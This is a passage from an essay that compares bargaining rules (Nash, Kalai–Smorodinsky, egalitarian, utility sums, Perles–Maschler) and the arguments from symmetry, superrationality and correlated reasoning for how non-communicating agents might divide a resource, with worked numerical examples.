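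In the running example, consider the figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (0.618, 0.618). The full feasible set contains this figure, and each agent's maximum is still 1. By monotonicity, neither agent can get less than 0.618 in the full set. No feasible outcome gives one agent more than 0.618 without giving the other less, so (0.618, 0.618) must be the choice there too. If the agents' maximums differ, scale invariance lets us rescale both to 1 first.

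Nash's theorem and the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem together show that no efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule can satisfy both IIA and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity is also rather limited. Lifting the cap of 0.6 on B's utility enlarges the feasible set and removes none of A's options, yet under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule A's utility falls from 0.781 to 0.618. Anyone who thinks that nobody should lose when the feasible set grows will have to reject this rule too.

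### Equal gains on a shared scale

The egalitarian rule meets that stronger demand. It raises both agents' utilities equally from the disagreement point until no further equal increase is feasible. If the feasible set grows, this process stops no earlier, so neither agent loses. The rule also satisfies IIA. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) studies a wider family of rules in which the agents' gains keep a fixed ratio, such as two to one. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the idea to groups in which smaller coalitions can also cooperate, and proves that, given some weak additional axioms, only egalitarian rules are monotonic.

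The egalitarian rule also has an advantage when agents settle in stages. Suppose A and B first divide half of the resource, then treat the result as the disagreement point when they bargain over the whole. The egalitarian rule gives each of them 0.366 at the first stage and 0.618 at the end, the same final result as settling everything at once. Kalai called this property step-by-step negotiation. Under the Nash rule, settling in stages leaves A with 0.607 instead of 0.667. The property is valuable to agents who cannot communicate, because each may not know whether the other sees their situation as one problem or two.

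In exchange for all this, the egalitarian rule gives up scale invariance. In the units given, A's share is 0.618, which matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky share only because both agents' maximum is 1. If we double B's units, equal gains require *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), and A's share rises to about 0.828. B's preferences have not changed, but its share has fallen from 38% to 17%. Two agents who cannot communicate must therefore find the same exchange rate between their utilities before they can apply the rule.

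The egalitarian rule can also be wasteful. If B's utility cannot exceed 0.1, the rule gives both agents 0.1, although A could have 0.99 without reducing B's utility. Letting A take the rest once B has reached its limit would avoid this waste but violate monotonicity, because A's utility would fall from 0.99 to 0.618 if B's limit were removed.

### Is scale invariance reasonable?

Nash's reason for scale invariance, that different units can represent the same preferences, seems hard to dispute. But the axiom makes the division depend on very little. In *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018) imagine two risk-neutral people bargaining over a prize worth 1 euro to one of them and either 1 euro or 1,000 euros to the other. The Nash rule divides the prize the same way in both cases. They doubt that only attitudes to risk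 should matter.

Under the Nash rule, an agent gets more utility when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates this with a problem that has the same utilities as the running example, in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff. They settle on a rate of 1/2 when both value the rate linearly, but it falls to 1/3, in the Union's favour, when the candidate becomes more risk-averse. This is plausible as a prediction about risk-averse negotiators. It is harder to see why B's dislike of gambles that neither agent will take should make B accept less from an agent it will never meet.

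De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, traces the difficulty to working only with utilities. Two people who value money linearly and have $4 to divide might reasonably take $2 each. Now suppose every dollar the first person gives up provides the second with $4. If we measure the second person's utility in units of $4, the feasible set is the same as before, so a rule that uses only utilities must give the first person $2 and the second $8. Dividing four apples and four bananas can also produce this set, if one person only counts pieces of fruit and the other likes a balanced mixture. Nash's symmetry axiom applies to all three problems, although the two people are obviously in the same position only in the first.

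De Clippel nevertheless recovers the Nash rule in a model that describes the goods themselves. He restates efficiency, equal treatment and IIA for lotteries over goods, then adds an axiom that preferences about unavailable options should not affect the choice. Scale invariance follows from these axioms without being assumed, which is a better defence than declaring that only utilities count. The result also slightly favours the Nash rule over its closest rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because the corresponding result for that rule holds only if the agents can bargain over more than one good.

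A stronger requirement than ignoring units is to use only the order of each agent's preferences. The rule must then choose the same outcome after any order-preserving change to the utility numbers, such as squaring them when they are positive. In 1969 Lloyd Shapley showed that no rule for two agents can meet this requirement while also being efficient and leaving both agents better off than disagreement.

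To see why, suppose the frontier is the straight line on which the utilities *u* and *v* add up to 1. Replace *u* with *u*² and *v* with 1 − (1 − *v*)². Both changes preserve the order of each agent's preferences and leave 0 and 1 fixed. A point (*u*, 1 − *u*) on the frontier moves to (*u*², 1 − *u*²), which is also on the frontier. The problem is therefore unchanged, so a rule must choose the same point. But the requirement also forces the chosen point to move with the utilities, so its *u* must equal *u*². The only solutions are 0 and 1, which give everything to one agent.

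With three or more agents, this obstacle disappears, and Thomson mentions a rule that is efficient, treats the agents alike and survives all such changes. For two agents, a rule has to use something besides how they rank outcomes that involve no risk. Nash used their preferences over gambles, and the egalitarian rule uses a comparison between people. De Clippel observes that preferences over gambles are themselves only an ordering. This makes Nash's choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a comparison between people would be a mistake.

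### Adding up utilities

Another natural idea is to maximise the agents' total utility. Its best support is a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi. Suppose a compromise ranks gambles consistently, as a single rational agent would, and never ranks one gamble below another if everyone likes the first at least as much. The compromise must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Oesterheld points out that it even allows an agent to give positive weight only to itself.

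The usual choice is to scale each agent's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add the utilities with equal weights. The utilities in the running example already have this scale, and their sum, *x* + √(1 − *x*), is highest when √(1 − *x*) = 1/2, so A gets 0.75 of the resource.

This rule is very sensitive to the shape of the frontier. If both agents value the resource linearly, every division gives the same total, so the rule does not favour any of them. If the frontier instead bends outwards a little at (0.1, 0.95), the rule selects that point and leaves A with a tenth of its maximum utility. A bend at (0.95, 0.1) would leave B with a tenth instead. Scaling also has the odd consequence that B can gain by losing its best options. If B's utility cannot exceed 0.6, then 0.6 counts as 1, so each unit of B's utility has more weight and the rule raises B from 0.5 to 0.6.

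Oesterheld has two further objections to scaling utilities from 0 to 1, both about agents who would do better not to cooperate. A millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's preferences would spend half their fortune on them and get very little back. An agent that cares mainly about some rarely attainable state would also do badly, even with equal resources. Its scaled utility would stay near 0 in most situations, so maximizing the sum would nearly always favour a partner who sees outcomes as either good or bad and whose outcomes are easy to influence.

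Oesterheld suggests variance normalisation as a promising alternative. It scales each agent's utilities to have the same spread around their average, rather than the same distance between their extremes. Under certain assumptions, this gives every agent the same voting power, or the same chance of changing which option comes out best. Oesterheld's more basic requirement is that every agent should expect the same gain from the compromise. This also requires a comparison between agents, but an error in it would only change how much each agent gains, without causing anyone a loss.

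Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because it can leave an agent worse off than no deal would. In his counterexample, two agents each choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second agent changes its action | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Only the first agent changes its action | −1 | 3 | 2 |
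| Both change | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two agents' utilities have the same variance, so normalising them does not change which outcome has the highest sum. The rule requires the first agent to change its action, which lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the second agent's by 3. A rational agent that foresaw this would not take part.

The example has a flaw. The first agent can never get more than 0, so there are no gains to share, but Treutlein's model assumes that there are some. Adding a fifth outcome in which each agent gets 0.5 fixes this. Both agents now have something to gain, and the variances are no longer equal, but the normalised sum still selects the outcome in which the first agent loses 1. We could restrict the rule to outcomes and lotteries that leave nobody worse off on average. It would then choose the fifth outcome with probability 2/3 and the one it selected before with probability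 1/3. The first agent would get 0 on average and the second 1.33, so the first agent no longer expects to lose but still has no reason to cooperate.

The best reply is that agents should commit to maximising the sum of their utilities before they know whom this will favour. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents expect to control a machine that is equally likely to make strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send itself one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units. If each agent keeps its own cake, each expects a utility of 1.5. If they always send cake to each other, each expects 1.8. If they maximise the sum, all the cake goes to the agent who likes that flavour more, and each expects 2.2. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agent who prefers strawberry gets nothing, so the argument applies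 only to agents who can commit before they learn the flavour, or who would act as if they had.

### Settling two problems at once

The advantage of settling early is also the main argument for a rule that Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed in 1981. Its key axiom is super-additivity, which means that settling two problems together should give each agent at least as much as the total from settling them separately.

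The Nash rule does not have this property. Suppose A and B can divide one unit that both value linearly, and that in a separate problem A can gain 1 while B gains 0.1. If they settle the problems separately, A gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If they combine them, the Nash rule gives both agents 1.05, so A would refuse to combine them. The Perles–Maschler rule gives them 1.5 and 0.6 either way.

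The Perles–Maschler rule chooses the point halfway along the frontier between the two agents' best outcomes. The length of a short step along the frontier is defined as the square root of the product of the amounts by which the two agents' utilities change. Changing an agent's units multiplies the length of every step by the same number, so the halfway point stays where it is. In the running example, this point is where (1 − *x*)^(3/4) is one half, which gives A about 0.603 of the resource.

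The Perles–Maschler rule's weakness is that it violates monotonicity. In the earlier test, where the frontier improved from one through (0.75, 0.75) to one through (1, 0.7), the rule's solution moves to (0.5, 0.85). A loses a third of its utility although its options have improved, a much larger loss than B suffers under the Nash rule. The vertical part of the new frontier adds nothing to the rule's calculation, because A's utility does not change along it. Thomson notes that the rule has played no role in the recent literature. That may make other agents less likely to think of it, but it is not an argument against super-additivity.

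### How much better is the Nash rule than Kalai–Smorodinsky?

Treutlein considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule less suitable than the Nash rule for agents who cannot interact, and one of his reasons concerns fairness. Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule think it fairer because an agent with better options gets more. Treutlein replies that splitting gains equally makes sense only when the agents share a currency such as money, which agents with arbitrary utilities do not. This answers the fairness claim but does not support the Nash rule, whose equal percentage trade-offs are no more obviously fair without a currency.

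Treutlein's second reason involves three agents, two of whom have identical goals. They can create one extra unit of utility, and whatever goes to the shared goal benefits both agents who hold it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half a unit to the shared goal and half to the third agent. Treutlein thinks this is wrong because two of the three agents hold the shared goal. The Nash rule maximises *s*²(1 − *s*), where *s* is the shared goal's portion, so it gives that goal two thirds of the unit.

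Whether this counts in favour of the Nash rule depends on whether the number of agents with a goal should matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as bargainers on behalf of a person who is unsure which theory is true. They want the result to stay the same if one theory is listed as two identical copies. The weighted Nash rule achieves this if the copies split the original's weight, since *x*^α × *x*^β = *x*^(α+β). But if everyone has equal weight, the Nash rule gives more to a goal each time we count another holder. This is reasonable if every holder contributes resources, but less so if an agent could increase its share by running as two copies of itself. The objection doesn't arise when there are only two agents and they want different things.

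Treutlein's remaining reason is that the Nash rule has more support from both models of negotiation and plausible axioms. For larger groups this seems right. One list of axioms that singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for any number of agents includes monotonicity, a weakened form of IIA that applies only when the agents' maximums keep the same proportions, and a guarantee that each of *n* agents gets at least 1/*n* of its maximum. Treutlein finds such axioms contrived. But for two agents, Kalai and Smorodinsky need the same number of axioms as Nash, and theirs are no harder to state. In online searches, Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash rule as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but this is evidence about economists' habits, not about whether IIA is a better axiom than monotonicity.

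Some of the rivals are also more closely related to the Nash rule than their axioms suggest. Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules, due to Joel Sobel, which scale both agents' utilities from 0 to 1 and then maximise an average of them. The lower the parameter *a*, the more the average favours the worse-off agent. With *a* = 1 it is the ordinary average, which gives A 0.75 in the running example. As *a* approaches 0, the rule approaches the Nash rule and A's share approaches 0.667. With *a* = −1 the share is 0.647, and as *a* falls without limit the rule approaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives 0.618. All these rules are efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant, at least where they give a single answer. Only an additional axiom such as IIA separates the Nash rule from the others, and an agent who cares slightly more about the worse-off party has no obvious reason to accept it.

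### Would rejecting any of these axioms be irrational?

Each pair of numbers in the table gives A's utility and then B's. The last column is about the test in which every rule starts from (0.75, 0.75).

| Rule | Running example | B's utility capped at 0.6 | After the options improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.667, 0.577 | 1, 0.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.781, 0.468 | 0.769, 0.769 |
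| Egalitarian, in the units given | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.769, 0.769 |
| Sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.64, 0.6 | 1, 0.7 |
| Perles–Maschler | 0.603, 0.630 | 0.857, 0.378 | 0.5, 0.85 |

Efficiency comes closest to being a requirement of rationality, since both agents can lose if a rule violates it. But agents who cannot negotiate may sensibly risk some inefficiency by asking for a little less than their rule allows, in case the other asks for a little more.

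IIA, monotonicity, scale invariance and super-additivity are different because they link choices across problems. Thomson calls such axioms relational. In the running example, an agent who proposes 0.618 violates none of them by that proposal alone. To find a violation, we have to ask what the agent would propose if B's options were different, or if we measured utility differently. A and B have opposed interests and no joint preferences, so a change in their agreement when irrelevant options disappear doesn't suggest incoherent preferences in the way that a similar change in one person's choices might.

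Most of these rules sometimes reward agents for destroying options. Under the Nash rule, B would gain if the improved options vanished, and under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A gains from a cap on B. The scaled sum is probably the worst in this respect, since B gains from a cap on itself. Only the egalitarian rule never rewards agents for destroying options. Such rewards may make a rule unattractive, especially to agents who can alter their options beforehand, but an agent that follows the rule does not contradict itself.

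Defenders of the Nash rule have one more argument, which needs neither scale invariance nor symmetry as an axiom. It requires that each agent get at least the average of its disagreement utility and its maximum, which is what it would expect from a fair coin toss that gave the winner its best outcome and the loser no gain. Rachmilevitch reports Hervé Moulin's proof that only the Nash rule satisfies both this condition and IIA, and calls it probably the simplest and most elegant derivation of the rule. The condition is appealing, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Perles–Maschler rules also satisfy it, but an egalitarian can reject it. With B's units doubled, equal gains leave B with 41% of its maximum, and an egalitarian who thinks the doubled units are the right ones will say that a coin toss would have given B too much.

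Whether that egalitarian is making a mistake depends on where the units come from. If the agents have a common measure, such as money or a shared view of how to compare their welfare, it is reasonable to use it, and Kıbrıs also holds that different applications may call for different axioms. If they have none, the egalitarian share depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and an agent that treats its own choice as binding on a stranger has made something close to an error. Agents with unlike goals who cannot communicate will often lack a common measure, which gives them good reason to prefer a scale-invariant rule. But the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Perles–Maschler and scaled-sum rules are all scale-invariant, and in the running example they give A shares ranging from 0.603 to 0.75.

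## Does symmetry between the agents settle the division?

Someone who thinks there is one rational division may prefer to argue from the symmetry between the agents instead of defending IIA or monotonicity. If both agents are fully rational and know the same facts, neither has an advantage, so it's hard to see why either should get more.

### The argument from equal rationality

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

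1. Both agents are rational and have the same information, so they reach the same conclusion about what each should get, just as Hofstadter's two children both get 39.
2. Each agent knows this, so each can work out what the other will expect.
3. In a symmetric problem, whatever is true of A's position is also true of B's. Any reason to give A more is equally a reason to give B more.
4. They cannot both get more than the other, so the only conclusion they can share is that they get the same.

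Nash had something like this in mind when he described the agents as equally skilled at bargaining. "Skill" is misleading because it suggests that one agent might outwit the other, and nobody can outwit a fully rational opponent. In Harsanyi's version, which the economist Thomas Schelling quotes and then attacks in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), neither party in a symmetric situation will grant the other better terms than it would receive in return, so they share the gain equally. If two firms share a market and have the same costs, size, resources and even personalities, everyone will expect them to agree on equal profits.

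In 1957 Harsanyi stated the principle more generally and called it the fundamental postulate of the theory. Under this postulate, swapping the facts about the two agents must turn the formula for A's best strategy into the formula for B's. This version also covers asymmetric problems, because B must do in A's position whatever A would do there.

Superrationality starts from the same premise, but whereas Harsanyi concludes only that both agents will expect the same division, Hofstadter concludes that each can choose as if it were choosing for both. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* criticises this kind of reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma. Two rational players will make the same choice, but that conclusion about how they play does not justify assuming that if one cooperated, the other would too. Evidential decision theorists will not be persuaded, but the criticism does not affect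 Harsanyi's argument, because he never asks what one agent would do if the other chose differently.

### Schelling's objection

Schelling's essay "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory", first published in 1959, asks what mistake two players make if they settle on an unequal division. Suppose they can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it. Both value money linearly, and they readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. B expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected to get it, and knew that A knew this. Their expectations were all correct and consistent with each other. We can't point to an error, though we might wonder how the players came to have these expectations.

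Defining rationality to include symmetry would make the players irrational, but only by adding symmetry as a separate axiom, not by deriving it from rationality. Asking the players for their reasons doesn't help either, because any grounds will do if each player confidently expects the other to use them. They might say that a sign on the blackboard read "A $80, B $20", or that they had heard of two other players who divided the money this way.

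Schelling separates two claims in Harsanyi's argument. The first is that there is an outcome that any rational player can recognise as the one every rational player would recognise. The second is that mathematical symmetry determines this outcome. The players who choose $80 and $20 fit the first claim but contradict the second. They reject step 3 above because the sign on the blackboard distinguishes A from B. Step 3 holds only if we ignore everything outside the mathematical description of the problem.

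The players do need some clue to help them choose the same division. If they divide $100 to the nearest cent and both get something, there are 9,999 possible divisions, so two players choosing at random would almost never match. Schelling grants that in a game with no details except its mathematics, symmetry is an extremely helpful clue, and perhaps the only one. But if symmetry matters only as a clue, a more noticeable clue can replace it. Which clues two players will both notice is an empirical question.

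Schelling suspects that the Nash rule gets some of its appeal from helping people coordinate. Imagine two partners who see a Pareto frontier and win the same prize if they both pick the same point on it, whichever point that is. They have no conflict of interest, so fairness and bargaining power are irrelevant. Schelling conjectures that people who already find the Nash rule appealing would still pick the Nash outcome, because they need a unique point and the rule supplies one. They would then expect each other to pick it when their interests do conflict, which would discourage anyone from holding out for something else. But mathematics supplies other unique points too. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a solution that conflicts with Nash's, and Schelling takes this as a sign that even mathematicians' tastes in mathematics may differ too much for them to coordinate.

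Harsanyi and Schelling were arguing about negotiation, but their dispute is even more relevant to agents who cannot negotiate. Suppose two negotiators must reach agreement by midnight and can change their offers equally quickly. At some point each must make its final offer, and neither can see the other's in time to respond. If the negotiators expect this last stage to produce a particular efficient division, either of them can insist on that division by waiting. Schelling remarks that they need not show up until 11:59, or at all. He compares them to runners who all know that they are equally fast, and so have no reason to run a race that will end in a tie. Earlier talk can still matter if it makes one division stand out, but otherwise perfectly symmetric negotiation turns into the demand game.

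### Harsanyi's reply

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that Harsanyi answered in 1961 with a postulate of strong rationality, that rational behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs. A sign on the blackboard does not change the payoffs, so rational players would ignore it. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten later looked for a natural rule that would select one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, and published their theory in 1988.

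Harsanyi (1962), in *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games*, holds that a few additional postulates yield a definite solution for every known class of games. His later chapter *Rationality postulates for game situations* (1977) explains why he thought more postulates were needed. What A should do depends on what B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do. Harsanyi calls this a vicious circle and thinks game theory can break it only with criteria for what rational players can expect of each other.

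The circle is real, but our need for a way out does not show that a rational one exists. Harsanyi also concedes something to Schelling by calling the postulate "additional". A player who follows the blackboard, correctly expecting the other to do the same, maximises its expected utility and violates only the added postulate. If it ignored the blackboard to satisfy strong rationality, both players could end up with nothing.

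Agents who know almost nothing about each other's surroundings have no blackboard, so Harsanyi's postulate describes their situation more closely. But it still excludes things they might both notice. In the running example, both agents know that they are dividing one unit of a resource, and half of it is an obvious amount to demand. A sensible agent might use this fact, but a theory that uses only utilities can't.

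### A self-confirming theory need not be unique

An older argument limits what a theory of rational play can recommend. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Suppose a correct theory tells each player exactly what to do. Rational players know the theory, so each can use it to predict the other's choice. If A could do better by departing from the theory when B follows it, a rational A would do so, and the theory would be wrong about rational play. The recommended choices must therefore be best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium.

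In the demand game, however, every exact division is an equilibrium, so a theory could recommend any of them and pass this test. Myerson reports that Schelling raised this difficulty about theories like Harsanyi's. Any theorist can regard their own way of selecting equilibria as self-enforcing once everyone accepts it.

To conclude that there is only one answer, we must also assume that the game has a unique solution. Sugden stresses that this does not follow from the players' common knowledge that they are rational. He also describes a game that poses a problem for the assumption. A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if they match and B wins if they differ, and the winner gets 2 if A showed heads and 1 if A showed tails. The game has only one equilibrium, in which each shows heads with probability 1/3. But if B does that, A gets 2/3 on average whatever A does, so A has no reason to choose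 that probability over any other. Even a game with a single equilibrium may therefore lack a uniquely rational choice.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* proves that if two players know each other's payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know what each believes about the other's choice, their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, but two strangers in the demand game lack that knowledge.

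### What impartiality leaves open

Suppose we accept the symmetry axiom despite all this. Consider the mirror image of the running example, in which A has the diminishing returns and B does not. An impartial rule must give B in the mirror image whatever it gives A in the original. A symmetric problem is its own mirror image, so an impartial rule must give both agents the same utility. The running example differs from its mirror image, so impartiality only requires that the rule's two answers mirror each other.

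All the main rules pass this test. The Nash rule gives A two thirds of the resource in the running example and one third in the mirror image. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 0.618 in the first case and 0.382 in the second. A rule that gave nine tenths of the resource to whichever agent was less averse to risk would pass too. Harsanyi's general principle requires only that the formula keep its form when we swap the agents. All these rules treat the agents alike in this sense, so we cannot use equal treatment to choose among them.

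With scale invariance, symmetry also settles every problem that becomes symmetric when we change the agents' units. If A and B both valued the resource linearly, for example, the answer would still be an equal split if we measured B's utility in units ten times smaller. But no change of units makes the running example symmetric, because the frontier is lopsided even though each agent's best possible utility is already 1.

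We can also measure how much the symmetry axiom contributes by dropping it. The weighted Nash rule then chooses the division that maximises *x*^α × (√(1 − *x*))^(1−α), where α, between 0 and 1, is A's share of the bargaining power. The maximum is where α/*x* = (1 − α)/(2(1 − *x*)), so A gets 2α/(1 + α) of the resource.

| A's share of the power, α | A's share of the resource | Rule that gives the same division |
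|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.333 | – |
| 0.333 | 0.500 | Equal split of the resource |
| 0.432 | 0.603 | Perles–Maschler |
| 0.447 | 0.618 | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| 0.500 | 0.667 | Nash |
| 0.600 | 0.750 | Sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 |
| 0.818 | 0.900 | – |

As α goes from 0 to 1, A's share does too.

The table also shows that, in this problem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule acts like a weighted Nash rule that gives A slightly less than half of the weight. When B's utility cannot exceed 0.6, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 0.781 of the resource, which corresponds to an α of 0.641. The implied weights change with the problem, though they are equal whenever the problem is symmetric. Symmetry alone allows this variation, but IIA rules it out, because together with scale invariance it requires the same weights in every problem. An argument that symmetry supports the Nash rule in an asymmetric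 problem therefore depends heavily on IIA, which an agent can reject without being irrational.

Equally rational agents can also differ in other ways, for example in the resources they contribute or the number of people they act for. We can impartially give B more weight for having more of something we think should count, but not for being B. Suppose A weights the two agents equally and demands two thirds of the resource. B weights them by the number of people each acts for, and B acts for twice as many as A, so B demands half. Both principles are impartial, but the demands add up to 7/6 of the resource, so both agents get nothing.

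### Superrationality when the agents differ

Hofstadter's argument has the same limit. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) defines it formally, but only for symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies and swapping the players changes nothing. Superrational players consider only the outcomes in which they all choose the same strategy, and pick the one with the highest payoff. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would prefer that the other swerve, superrational players both swerve.

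The running example qualifies because we can make its demand game symmetric by replacing B's utility with B's share of the resource. This changes nothing that matters, since Fourny's payoffs express only an order of preference. The best demand that both agents can make is then half of the resource, whereas the Nash rule prescribes a split of two thirds and one third.

This answer assumes that demands for equal shares are the same choice. Suppose we instead match each demand *x* by A with a demand of *x*/2 by B if *x* is at most 2/3, and with 2*x* − 1 if it is higher. We can still swap the agents. For example, if A demands 0.8 and B demands 0.2, then after the swap A demands 0.4 and B demands 0.6, which also add up to 1. In general, compatible demands remain compatible and higher demands remain higher, so the game is just as symmetric as before. But the matched demands that use up the resource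 are now 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and other matchings single out other divisions. Matching equal shares is simpler, but that is a reason based on simplicity rather than symmetry.

The agents could also treat the choice of a bargaining rule as their shared action. If both are sure to adopt the same rule, their demands will be compatible. But unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no shared choice is better for both agents, because A prefers the Nash rule and B prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

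Several writers have tried to extend superrationality to asymmetric games. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) considers agents that choose programs which respond to each other, but this creates too many equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents could use a program that cooperates 30% of the time with copies of itself and always defects against anything else. Neither could gain by switching, though both would prefer to cooperate all the time. Kosoy therefore limits how many layers of threats the programs can contain, and expects full cooperation to be the only equilibrium left when one layer is allowed. Kosoy leaves open whether the method always gives efficient results in other games.

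Kosoy has since proposed a different method, which looks for local symmetries. Two players are interchangeable if we can match up their options so that swapping the players preserves the order of everyone's payoffs. We can then treat them as one player who chooses for both. If the whole game has no such symmetry, we can group the options into bundles, so that the players first choose among bundles and then play a smaller game within the chosen bundle. Either stage may be symmetric on its own. This method always produces some answer, because we can choose bundles that make the players decide one after another. But their order would be arbitrary, so Kosoy prefers solutions that use as much symmetry as possible.

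The method recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it does badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different places. Suppose each person gets 3 if they meet at that person's favourite place and 2 if they meet at the other. A person who goes alone gets 1 at their favourite place and 0 at the other. The only local symmetry solution is for each person to go to their own favourite place and get 1, although both would get more by meeting at either place.

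Kosoy thinks that if each player could also choose by a coin flip, both would. They always meet and average 2.5 each if they can see the same coin, but they meet only half the time and average 1.5 if they flip separate coins. Agents who cannot communicate may have no shared coin unless both can observe the same random event.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had been similarly pessimistic about a game with two equilibria, each favouring a different player. Any reason one player had for insisting on its favourite, the other had too, so both seemed bound to lose. Schelling replied that the players should look for any clue that favours one of them, and that a rational player can accept the smaller share if the clue favours the other. This seems right to me, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. An agent that insists on symmetry here harms both itself and the other agent.

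Kosoy's method covers only finite games without random choices, so it does not yet apply to a full bargaining problem, which includes lotteries.

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden asks how evidential cooperation works between agents with different options, where one agent's choice is evidence that others will do something analogous but it is unclear what counts as analogous. Finnveden suggests treating the use of a decision procedure as the action. Each agent looks for a joint plan that everyone expects to gain from, given how strongly one agent's use of the procedure indicates that the others use it too. The plan should also be efficient, fair and easy to coordinate on.

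In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure has Bob send *t* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*t* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *t*. Both gain if *t* is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33 as the most natural figure, because each would then expect to gain about 17 cents.

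Finnveden also works out when such a deal is possible. For each agent, we multiply its perceived influence on the other by the benefit it can provide per dollar it gives up. A deal exists if the product of the two results exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. If each agent's influence were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the product would be 0.8 and no payment would suit them both.

This condition determines whether the agents can cooperate, but not on what terms. The $2.33 comes from equalising the expected gains, as the egalitarian rule does. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both give $2.25, which leaves Alice with an expected gain of 12.5 cents and Bob with 25 cents. Equalising what the two actually gain when both take part would require $3, and Bob would then expect to lose by following the plan. The procedure requires a fair plan, but the agents have to decide for themselves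 what is fair. Finnveden acknowledges that they could also look for another procedure that benefits them more. Bob would have a reason to look for one that uses the Nash rule.

### Correlated reasoning supports many divisions

Treutlein shows that more than one division can fit the beliefs that agents with correlated reasoning have about each other, so they may still need a principle of fairness to choose one. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced the dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given what it indicates about the others. Treutlein extends it to agents who are unsure about each other's values and who can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much of a resource to give.

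His result is a folk theorem, which in game theory means a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

Alice and Bob's trade shows why. Without cooperation, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Suppose both expect Alice to give 1 unit and Bob to give 1.5, and each takes any other choice of their own as a sign that the other will give nothing. Each then does best to give the expected amount. Alice expects 10.5 if she gives 1 unit and at most 10 otherwise, while Bob expects about 4.1 if he gives 1.5 units and at most about 3.2 otherwise.

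But the same reasoning works for other amounts:

| Bob gives in return for 1 unit | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.2 | 4.17 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.86 |

In each row, both agents do better than they would without cooperation, so beliefs of the same kind can support every row. The correlation gives Alice and Bob a reason to cooperate, because without the correlation the only dependency equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, in which each keeps everything. But Alice can rely on the correlation only once she has a reason to associate her gift with a particular amount from Bob, and the theorem allows any amount that leaves them both better off.

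## Would agents converge on the simplest rule?

If one rule is much simpler than its rivals, Alice and Bob might both find it and expect each other to find it. Alice would then have a reason to associate her gift with one particular amount from Bob.

### The argument from parsimony

Treutlein argues that a rule can be evidence of what distant agents will do only if it is simple. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's only if Bob is likely to repeat the reasoning behind it. If her rule contained several arbitrary constants, she would have no reason to think Bob had picked the same ones. Plausible axioms help other agents find the rule. An agent who looks for such axioms and finds some can expect a similar agent to look too, and to find the same ones.

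Economists have studied bargaining for decades, so Treutlein thinks they have probably found the solutions that are plausible and easy to find. Other reasoners are more likely to find these too, which would make economics a guide to how distant agents bargain. He expects agents in many parts of the universe to discover the product of the gains first and therefore treat it as a Schelling point.

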